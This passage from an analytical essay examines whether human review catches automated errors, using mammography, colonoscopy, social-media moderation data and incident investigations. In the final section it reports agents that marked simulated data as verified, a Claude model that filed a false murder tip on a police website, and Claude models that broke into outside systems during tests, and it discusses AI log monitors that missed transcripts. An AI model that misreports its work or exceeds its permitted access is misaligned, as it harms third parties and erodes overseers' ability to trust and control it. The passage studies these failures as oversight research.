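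Radiologists might have found more than 20 cancers if the label had not reassured them. In a small experiment that Sánchez describes, readers found 71% of the cancers that an AI had missed when they read alone, but only 39% when they could see that the AI had flagged nothing. The German data allow a rough check of this effect in practice, because the AI also assessed the control group's mammograms without showing radiologists the results. In that group, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms that the AI considered normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 when radiologists could use the AI. At the control group's rate, radiologists who could use the AI would have found 36 cancers instead of 20.

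This looks like automation bias, but radiologists who stopped looking carefully should have flagged fewer of these mammograms. Instead, about 5% went to a group discussion in both the AI and control groups, and radiologists recalled slightly more women in the AI group. With only 45 cancers in total, the gap could be due to chance. Radiologists also chose which mammograms to read with AI, so the two sets may have differed. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled normal and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones, but the ones labelled normal were probably easier, and the study could not measure reading times in the control group.

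Even if the label did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the AI's alerts more than offset them. When a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert asked the radiologist to look again. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist would have caught some of these anyway, but probably not as many as 188, which would leave only 16 extra diagnoses from the alerts.

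Radiologists also responded very differently to these alerts than clinicians did to the drug alerts. The alerts appeared for fewer than one mammogram in a hundred, roughly one in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, and radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on cases with an alert. Clinicians seem to pay attention to alerts that are rare and often right.

### When the reader and the AI disagree

When two readers disagree about a mammogram, other radiologists usually settle the matter in a step called arbitration or consensus. An AI reader disagrees with people more often than a second person does, so it saves routine readings but adds hard cases to arbitrate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that replacing one of two readers with AI would cut total reading time by 32% but increase arbitration readings by 60%.

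Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested how well arbitrators handle those cases. They used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres, with records of which women developed cancer over the following 39 months. They kept the original first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with a Google AI's. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in normal work. For comparison, the pairs also arbitrated the cases using the two original human readers' decisions.

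The "before" columns show what would have happened if every flag had led to a recall:

| Share recalled | Reader and AI, before arbitration | Reader and AI, after | Two readers, before | Two readers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
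| All cancers | 65.4% | 49.2% | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| Women without cancer | 11.8% | 3.2% | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Before arbitration, the reader and AI together flagged about twice as many interval cancers as two human readers did. Arbitration removed most of that advantage, and across all cancers it cut the lead of the reader and AI from 9.7 percentage points to 1.2.

The arbiters apparently could not tell the AI's early warnings from its false alarms. The reader or the AI had flagged 124 of the cancers that appeared later, and the arbiters dismissed three-quarters of those flags. They also dismissed 74% of the AI's recalls of women who had no cancer, but only about 7% of the cancers that the original readers had found.

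The arbiters were not necessarily careless. In all, they overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, and experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of them. For 36 of the 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbiters were right to reject those marks. It had marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24 cases. Many of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse, and the arbiters may have dismissed a mark because they saw no change there since the earlier images.

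With the AI, arbitration also prevented about 3,860 recalls of women without cancer, but it lost 117 cancers, about one for every 33 unnecessary recalls avoided. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how the harm of one late diagnosis compares with the harm of 33 frightening false alarms.

These figures are a fairly direct test of the concentration claim, and they show that most failures did not occur at the final human decision. With the AI in place, 367 cancers went without a recall. For 250 of them, neither the AI nor the first reader had flagged anything. The arbiters had dismissed flags for the other 117, about a third of the total, and some of the dismissed flags had pointed to the wrong place.

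The case for arbitration as the binding constraint is stronger. A more sensitive AI would achieve little if arbiters kept dismissing three-quarters of its additional finds, while better judgement by arbiters could preserve much of what the existing AI detects. But the best way to improve arbiters' judgement may be to change the AI. Warren and colleagues suggest that it should show its confidence, use earlier images and mark fewer irrelevant areas. In Lijo's terms, these changes would reduce the time it takes to find an error.

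Consensus panels in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial also treated the AI's flags with more suspicion than radiologists' flags. According to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, the panels recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone, and 57.2% of those flagged by two radiologists.

Women recalled because of the AI were 85% more likely to have cancer, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. This suggests that the panels demanded more evidence before acting on the AI's flags and may have dismissed some cancers as a result. They had some reason to be suspicious, since multiplying the two figures shows that a flag from the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis only about 60% as often as a flag from one radiologist. But this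 too depends on the panels' decisions, because a woman they wrongly declined to recall would not have been diagnosed at that stage. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers were concerned that radiologists agreed with the AI too often when it was wrong and too seldom when it was right.

In Scotland, reviewers overruled the AI almost as often as doctors override drug alerts, but the review was still valuable. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom two human readers had decided not to recall. Reviewers re-examined these cases, usually for less than 30 seconds, and recalled only 55 women, overruling the AI 95.9% of the time. Eleven of the 55 had cancer, raising the number of cancers found by a tenth. In ordinary arbitration, people had already decided not to recall four of the 11. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have data on interval cancers, so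 nobody knows how many of the other 1,290 women had cancer.

A similar arrangement elsewhere found no additional cancers. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes nearly 10,000 screenings in which an AI alone flagged 1,135 women. Reviewers recalled one of them, and she did not have cancer. The AI also missed eight cancers that radiologists had flagged. Either this AI was much less useful than the one in Scotland or the reviewers dismissed its correct flags, and only later diagnoses could show which.

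People and AI also miss different kinds of cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on adding an AI to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women in Germany. The AI found ten cancers that both readers had missed, while the number of cases sent to the consensus meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, all of a lower-risk type. The AI missed 13 cancers that people found, four of which were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

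Counting every cancer equally would therefore overstate how much the AI helps prevent harm. But the numbers are small, and the AI missed about as many of the 40 higher-risk cancers as an average human reader did, five compared with four. Removing the human reader is dangerous mainly because the person and the AI miss different cancers, and less because the AI reads poorly.

### Detection without AI after doctors have used it

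Screening trials measure how people perform with AI, but Bainbridge worried about how they would perform without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this among 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera) at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI that points out possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

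Sánchez reports that in the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If adenomas were equally common in both groups, the share of patients with adenomas in whom doctors found at least one fell by about a fifth.

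That condition is the main weakness of the study, which was retrospective and did not assign patients at random. The patients whom doctors examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas. Sánchez notes that seasonal variation or an existing trend could also explain the difference. The researchers adjusted for some other factors and still found a lower chance of detection after the centres introduced AI, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped rule out wider trends. Sánchez therefore treats the result as an early signal and found no other study that directly measured such a loss.

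The cause is also uncertain. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, at least compared with the slow decline Bainbridge had in mind. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point something out, or paid less attention in examinations they now considered second-rate. A quick recovery in their detection rate would suggest habit or inattention rather than lost skill, but the study did not follow the doctors long enough to show whether this happened.

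In two randomised trials, using similar tools raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 9 and 14 percentage points. Those gains are larger than the Polish loss, but they came from other hospitals, so they do not show whether the Polish patients were better or worse off overall. That depends on how much the AI helped at the four Polish centres and how often doctors there worked without it.

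## Field data on content moderation

Social media platforms let machines act alone more than hospitals or software firms do. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads for breaking its rules, and according to Social Media Today, software made 94.1% of those removals without human review. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year. These figures cover removals, appeals and reversals in detail, but they contain much less information about missed errors than the breast-screening data do.

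Moderation can go wrong in two ways, so q and s each have two meanings here. For the first error, leaving up a post that breaks the platform's rules, q is the share of posts that break the rules, and s is the share of those that the platform removes (recall). For the second, removing a post the platform should have kept, q is the share of removals that are wrong, and s is the share of those that someone later reverses. Platforms often publish precision, the share of removals that are right, which is one minus the second q.

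### From upload to appeal

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes what happens to a post. Rate limits stop accounts that act too fast, as bots do. Matching software compares the post with material that Meta has already found to break its rules. A classifier estimates how likely the post is to break a particular rule. Depending on the results, the system leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or puts it in a queue for a human reviewer. Posts that are dangerous, spreading quickly or likely to break a rule get priority in the queue.

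Before Facebook acts on a post, a moderator can change the outcome only if the software has queued the post for review. If Facebook removes the post, its author can appeal. If the software leaves a harmful post up, a moderator will probably see it only if a user reports it or the software selects it later. Users who report a post can appeal if Facebook keeps it up.

The DSA bars platforms from deciding appeals by automated means alone and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions, but supervision can involve much less than reading each appeal. Meta's median time to decide an appeal across Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours.

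Users who lose an appeal can sometimes go to the Oversight Board, which reviews a small number of Meta's decisions, or to an independent dispute body certified under the DSA. Platforms do not have to follow the dispute bodies' decisions. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 491 such decisions about Facebook, and 295 went against it. Meta implemented the decisions in 32% of disputes, so at most about half of the 295 took effect.

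### Removals and appeals on Facebook

Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other pieces of unpaid content in the EU in those six months. The mix of software and people varied greatly with the kind of violation:

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed by automation | Appeals as a share of removals | Appeals that succeeded | Restored on appeal, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
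| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 4% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 9% | 35% | 3.3% |

The percentages for appeals are approximate because some appeals concerned earlier removals.

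Human reviewers made most of the removals for bullying and violence, and few appeals in those categories succeeded. The reviewers may have been more accurate than the software. But whoever decides an appeal about an ambiguous threat sees the same words and applies the same rule as the first reviewer, and may repeat the same mistake. Swain and Guttmann expected this kind of dependence between a worker and a checker.

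Meta also publishes an automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions that it later reverses. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For written and other unpaid content on Facebook, it ranged across 24 languages from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. These rates are all above 4.1%, probably because the overall rate also covers items such as closed accounts, which Meta seldom restores.

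A low overturn rate can mean that the software makes few errors or that few of its errors get corrected. The rate was 6.3% in Irish, for which Meta had no dedicated reviewers, and 18.5% in German, for which it had 635. Meta's software is unlikely to be three times as accurate in Irish as in German, so the lower Irish rate probably reflects, at least in part, a smaller share of errors being corrected.

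### Errors that nobody rechecks

To estimate precision, the share of removals that were correct, Meta has people label a sample of removed posts, whether or not the poster complained. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that about one in ten removals was wrong. By mid-2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

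If 10% of Facebook's removals in the EU were wrong and appeals reversed 3.3% of all removals, appeals corrected at most about a third of the wrongful ones. This rough estimate applies a worldwide error rate to the EU and combines data from different periods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most wrongful removals are not reversed.

The success rate of appeals is a poor guide to the error rate because people choose which decisions to appeal. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally under the DSA. In the first half of 2025, outside dispute bodies overturned 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok decisions in the cases they closed. One of those bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on up to August 2025. That figure includes cases the user won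 by default because the platform did not send the content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

Harmful posts that stay up are harder to count. Facebook users in the EU filed 1.94 million appeals after reporting content that Facebook then kept, and Facebook removed about 190,000 items as a result. The 190,000 figure excludes harmful content that nobody reported, or that users reported without appealing the decision. For example, if everyone in a group agrees with a hateful post, they might never report it.

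Since the second half of 2025, the DSA's standard template has asked platforms to report the recall of their automated systems. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the figures for eight platforms. These are four of them:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
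| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Because violations are rare, Facebook's software can be almost 100% accurate and still miss nearly half of them. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and the software removes 520 of those and 22 posts that don't. Its precision is 96% and its recall is 52%. It is wrong about 502 posts in a million, so its accuracy is 99.95%.

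The platforms seem to define recall differently. YouTube's figure would mean that its software misses more than 998 of every 1,000 violations, while its recall for ads is 99.96%. TikTok's recall of 93.8% is close to 94.1%, the share of its removals that software made in the following six months. TikTok may therefore have divided its automated removals by all its removals. If so, a harmful post that neither software nor people found would not lower its recall.

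TikTok's reported accuracy also fell abruptly, from 99.2% in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025) to 91.8% in the second half. TikTok probably changed how it calculated the figure, because otherwise its error rate would have risen tenfold in six months.

Even the number of decisions is uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues compared the platforms' reports with a public database where the platforms must submit each decision. TikTok reported 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database contained only 169.2 million. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual, although it made them almost instantly.

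Meta's estimate of prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts, is the closest thing to a published escape rate. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced that AI would also help measure prevalence in the next reports. Some of the fall may therefore come from the new measurement method, and an AI that measures violations may miss the same posts as the AI that removes them.

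### The hard cases left to people

When software handles the easy posts, people can make most of the errors even if they are no worse at their work than before. Suppose a classifier decides 9,500 of 10,000 posts with 99% accuracy, and people judge the 500 borderline ones with 80% accuracy. The classifier makes 95 errors and the people make 100, so people make just over half of the errors although they judge only 5% of the posts. This effect is called hard-case selection below.

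Human reviewers reduce the system's total errors, even though errors are concentrated among their decisions. They make 100 errors on the 500 borderline posts, whereas the classifier would make 200 if it settled those posts itself and got 60% of them right.

Human reviewers can also seem to get worse when they are left with only the harder posts. Suppose they make 40 errors on the easier 300 of their posts and 60 on the harder 200. A better classifier then takes over the easier 300 and makes 30 errors on them. The reviewers' accuracy drops from 80% to 70% because they now judge only the harder posts, but total errors across the whole pipeline fall from 195 to 185.

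Whether the human step is the bottleneck depends on what each improvement costs. In the original example, raising the people's accuracy from 80% to 90% would prevent 50 errors, and raising the classifier's from 99% to 99.5% would prevent about 48. But if the platform pays for second opinions from people, it should probably start with the borderline posts, because one in five of the first decisions on those posts is wrong, compared with one in a hundred of the classifier's decisions.

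Meta plans to use less human review where software does well and to concentrate people on "the most sensitive and difficult areas". Its remaining reviewers' error rate should therefore rise even if their skill does not change.

### Workload and agreement

Platforms publish their number of moderators, but these figures are a poor guide to how long each moderator can spend on a post. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, and about 6.1 million of its removals were not fully automated. That is roughly 13 removals per moderator per working day. The real workload must be much larger, because moderators also handle appeals and review posts they decide to keep.

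In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), Paul Barrett of New York University reported that software and users flagged about three million items a day on Facebook, which had some 15,000 reviewers. If they looked at every item and worked five days a week, each reviewer judged about 280 items a day, with less than two minutes for each. In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that its reviewers made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. Haste may have contributed, but measuring its effect would require comparing the same reviewers at different speeds.

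Some of these errors are disagreements about what the rules mean. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross et al., 2016) found that internet users agreed very little on whether messages were hate speech, and that showing some of them a definition first did not improve agreement. Trained moderators with detailed rules should agree more often, but Meta's measurements suggest that their judgements can also shift. In late 2025, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this to changes in reviewer training and procedures that affected how people labelled the samples.

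That increase of about half is larger than the fall on Facebook that Meta later credited to language models. Better training may have made the labels more accurate, but it also makes figures from before and after the change hard to compare. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company may have two people label a sampled post, with a third to break ties. This reduces random mistakes but doesn't help if all three misunderstand the rule in the same way.

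### Spring 2020

In March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent many of their moderators home because of the coronavirus and relied more on classifiers. This was a natural experiment in reducing human review, because the change was unrelated to how well the moderators or the classifiers performed.

YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second, according to its transparency reports. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to about 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 49%. Restored videos went from 0.7% to 1.4% of all removals.

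Much of this increase was YouTube's choice. With fewer people to check borderline videos, the company could remove more of them or leave more up, and it decided to accept more wrongful removals. The figures therefore reflect both the loss of reviewers and a lower threshold for removal. They still suggest that human reviewers had been keeping many harmless videos online.

Facebook made the opposite kind of error. It acted on about 1.7 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the first quarter but only 0.9 million in the second, and attributed the fall to having fewer reviewers. If users posted about as much of this material as before, hundreds of thousands of items that reviewers would normally have acted on stayed up.

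The experiment supports the view that human review added a lot of safety in 2020, though lockdowns also changed what people posted and how much. It is weak evidence about the effect of removing moderators now, because classifiers have improved greatly since then. It also does not test whether moderators check less carefully as software improves, since many of them were absent.

### Fewer moderators in 2025 and 2026

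Meta changed its policies in January 2025 to allow more speech and used automated removal more selectively. It reported fewer mistakes as a result. But a platform that removes fewer posts will remove fewer by mistake even if its judgement does not improve, and may leave more harmful ones up, as Social Media Today pointed out. A Danish government publication, *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, cites the organisation Digitalt Ansvar's finding that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025.

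The next change was to replace reviewers. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) set out a plan to let AI lead wherever it consistently outperformed the existing system in tests. People would still write the rules, evaluate the AI and make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that by June AI was doing half of Meta's content review and the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff. Social Media Today reported that the number of Meta's moderators for the EU fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 within months. TikTok had 6,354 in October 2024, 70% more than it has now. It cut its safety staff again in July, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026).

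These cuts could violate Naito's capacity condition by leaving too few people to handle the remaining work, unless software reduces the workload as quickly. Meta employees told the Guardian in November that "skeleton teams" were now doing the moderation. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees also complained that the AI misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

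Meta disputes that its moderation is failing. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. In an earlier test, Meta's AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If these results hold in normal use, replacing human reviewers would improve safety more than training them would, at least for some kinds of violation.

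Meta and its employees could both be right, because an AI can make fewer mistakes than people overall but more on hard cases. Suppose people make 100 mistakes on routine posts and 20 on posts that require knowledge of a local culture, while an AI makes 70 and 34 on the same posts. The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes in total but 70% more on the posts that require local knowledge. It would then be best to give the AI the routine posts and keep enough people to handle the others.

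Software can also fail on a large scale before anyone intervenes. In late 2025, a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled wrongful removals. Such failures count against the concentration claim when the software removes posts without human review, since no moderator has a chance to stop them.

Meta's prevalence estimates stayed level for most kinds of violation through the first half of 2026. This is some evidence that Meta could reduce its staff without letting much more harm through. But the largest cuts may be yet to come, and the worldwide estimates could hide worse moderation in smaller languages. Before Meta deploys an AI, it already compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Publishing those comparisons by language and difficulty would show where people still do better.

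## Investigations of individual failures

Testing the concentration claim requires knowing whether the reviewer had a real chance to stop the failure, and an investigator can often establish this by reconstructing a single failure. Only one of the four human-AI cases below clearly involved reviewers with enough time and information to catch the error.

### Ninety-five failed runs

The largest set of reconstructions concerns AI agents working without people. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, researchers at Villanova University studied logs of failed runs by six systems in which several agents share a task, mostly answering research questions or writing programs. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, the evidence that it did, and the kinds of check that could have caught it. They recorded their findings in 38 fields defined by a written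 protocol.

A separate copy of Anthropic's Claude read each log from start to finish and filled in the fields. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude chose the same step in 40 of these, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the people were looking for the step whose correction would have saved the run, which need not be the first error.

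Errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), the logs contained evidence against the error. In 60 of those 68 (88%), agents either never mentioned the evidence (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated, then reported the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem rarely helped. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, often because the team was stuck in a loop. The team usually responded with a new plan that changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief, so it ended up in the same loop again. No response fully removed an error in any of the 95 runs. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the runs, since a team that fully corrected its error would probably have succeeded and been excluded from the sample.

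The same problem affects the 88%. Suppose agents had acted on contrary evidence in 600 other runs and succeeded as a result. They would have acted on it in 607 of 668 runs, or 91%, but the sample of failures would be the same. The figures describe how failed runs unfold and can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore evidence across all runs.

Claude also judged which checks would have addressed each error. It listed an independent judge who reads the neglected evidence in 70 runs, rules fixed at the start of the task in 64, and human review in 31. It never rated human review as the most direct remedy. This counts slightly against the binding-constraint claim, but nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place, and no people took part in the original runs.

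### A price that was two thousand times too low

In February 2026, a faulty software change cost Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, about $1.8 million. Moonwell's token holders, who vote on changes to the service, had approved it. Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, explained the fault in Moonwell's incident summary. The change altered how the service looked up the prices of several assets, including cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 units of the cryptocurrency ether. The software should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether, but it skipped this step, so Moonwell valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12.

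When a borrower's collateral falls too far in value, anyone can repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral. Automated traders could therefore take each cbETH by repaying about a dollar of debt, and they seized more than 1,000. Anthias soon cut the limits on cbETH lending and borrowing to almost nothing. But correcting the price took five days because it required another vote and a waiting period.

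The security researcher Krum Pashov pointed out that the records for the code listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. That label does not show who wrote the faulty part, whether a person had told the AI to write it that way, or whether an engineer working alone would have avoided the mistake.

This case best supports the concentration claim. The error was visible in the code before the change took effect, and people had days to find it and the power to refuse the change. Comparing the new price with the market price would have exposed the error in seconds. However, the voters probably relied on engineers to have checked the code, so thousands of votes could have added little to one engineer's review. A program could also make this comparison, so a more careful human reviewer may not have been the cheapest remedy.

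### Denials signed in batches

The health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX that compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. When the two did not match, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The German radiologists in the PRAIM study spent more than ten times as long on a mammogram that an AI had classified as normal.

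Former employees told the reporters that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' records. The doctor who signed would therefore not have seen even an error that was obvious from the record. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. Unless patients with wrongful denials were more likely to appeal than others, appeals would have corrected at most about one wrongful denial in twenty.

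The reporting does not establish what share of the denials were wrong. Cigna said that PXDX was a simple sorting tool without AI, that it covered common, low-cost procedures, and that it was used only after patients had received care, so no one went untreated because of it. Patients could still be billed for the care if Cigna denied the claim.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let others continue, including a claim that Cigna had let software make a decision that its policies reserved for a medical director. The ruling established only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a breach. A California law in force since 2025 requires a qualified professional, rather than AI alone, to decide whether care is medically necessary. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review medical-necessity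 denials individually and exercise independent judgement. An insurer could still appear to comply by having a doctor click once per claim instead of once per batch, so enforcement may depend on records of how long doctors spend on each claim and which files they open.

The failure occurred at the human step because Cigna's process required a doctor's signature but left no time for judgement. In 1.2 seconds, even an excellent doctor would catch almost no errors, so the failure does not show that Cigna's doctors were poor reviewers, and better training would not have prevented it.

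### A cartoon in the matching bank

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a man. Facebook removed it 16 months later, after its software matched the picture with one in a bank of images that break the rules. The Oversight Board found in September 2022 that a human reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake, and that the software had then also removed copies posted by other users.

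People corrected the error many times without fixing its source. Of the users whose posts of the cartoon were removed, 215 appealed, and 98% of them won. Each successful appeal restored one user's post, but the picture stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing it. Meta removed the picture from the bank only after the case reached the Board. As in the agents' failed runs, the evidence of a mistake was available but did not change the belief that caused it.

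The reviewer who added the cartoon was carrying out a production step, since the software used that decision as its input. The mistake therefore affected every copy of the cartoon, rather than one post as a moderator's mistake ordinarily would. Such decisions justify more effort to ensure accuracy than single removals do, for example by having a second person confirm each addition. The Board recommended reassessing banked images when many people appeal and most of them win, a remedy that does not depend on the first reviewer. If about 35% of appeals normally succeed, as on Facebook in the EU in early 2025, even ten successes in ten appeals would happen by chance less than once in 30,000 times.

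### A false tip that nobody noticed

People can also review an AI's actions afterward by reading its logs. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, presenting itself as someone who might know about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

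The tip did little damage because a police safeguard marked it as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips. The safeguard probably also helped keep the incident hidden, because no detective followed up the tip and discovered that it was false. The police learned of the incident only when Anthropic told them.

This failure counts against the concentration claim in its usual form. The testing process was automated, so no one had to approve the harmful act before it happened. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an international scientific assessment which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. The relevant human decision came earlier, when someone allowed a test to run on real websites with working forms. Afterwards Anthropic shut down the process, added a validation step for future tests and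 turned off internet access for Claude in all its internal testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the incidents of this kind found so far as having "minimal real-world impact".

Another of the company's searches shows how hard it is to review logs on this scale. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the tests' open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet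 access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work, to review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding known cases is an easier test than finding new ones, and a Claude model reviewing Claude's actions may share some of its blind spots.

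People limit how fast this kind of review can go, and hiring more of them would hardly help. Once an AI does the reading, how quickly an incident is detected depends on which logs the AI searches, what it looks for and how soon the search runs. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months partly because nobody had included the right logs in the search.

### Knowing how it ended

Investigators know the outcome, which makes errors look easier to spot than they were. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney measured this effect in 1991 by asking 112 anaesthetists to judge the anaesthesia care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. They wrote two versions of each case, with identical care but either a temporary or a permanent injury. The share of "appropriate" ratings was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

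Moonwell's missing multiplication is obvious to anyone who has read about the loss, but a reviewer beforehand would have seen a set of similar price settings, with no sign that any of them was wrong. Hindsight also makes proposed remedies, such as a program that compares prices, look easy, but a company that wanted to prevent every failure of this kind would have to build checks for many errors that never occur.

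Successful reviews seldom lead to investigations. If engineers had stopped 19 faulty price settings and missed one, their catch rate would be 95%, but the public would hear only about the one they missed. In aviation, confidential reports of near misses partly fill this gap. NASA has collected them from pilots and controllers since the 1970s, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The reports show how people catch errors but not how often, because reporting is voluntary.

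Some details of a case avoid both problems because they cover every decision, whatever its outcome. The 1.2 seconds at Cigna is an average over all the denials in the period, and the 98% covers all the appeals over the cartoon. These two figures are better evidence of how the review worked than anything in the Moonwell case, where the only known review is the one that failed.

None of the four cases can test the degradation claim, because that requires comparing reviewers of better machines with reviewers of worse ones. An investigator may find that a reviewer had stopped reading closely, but not whether the machine's track record was the reason. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* uses the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. The gap may first show in a serious case, because severe failures are too rare to correct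 people's trust. If so, an investigator will often find that the reviewer did what they had done on hundreds of uneventful days, and that their colleagues did the same.

### The moral crumple zone

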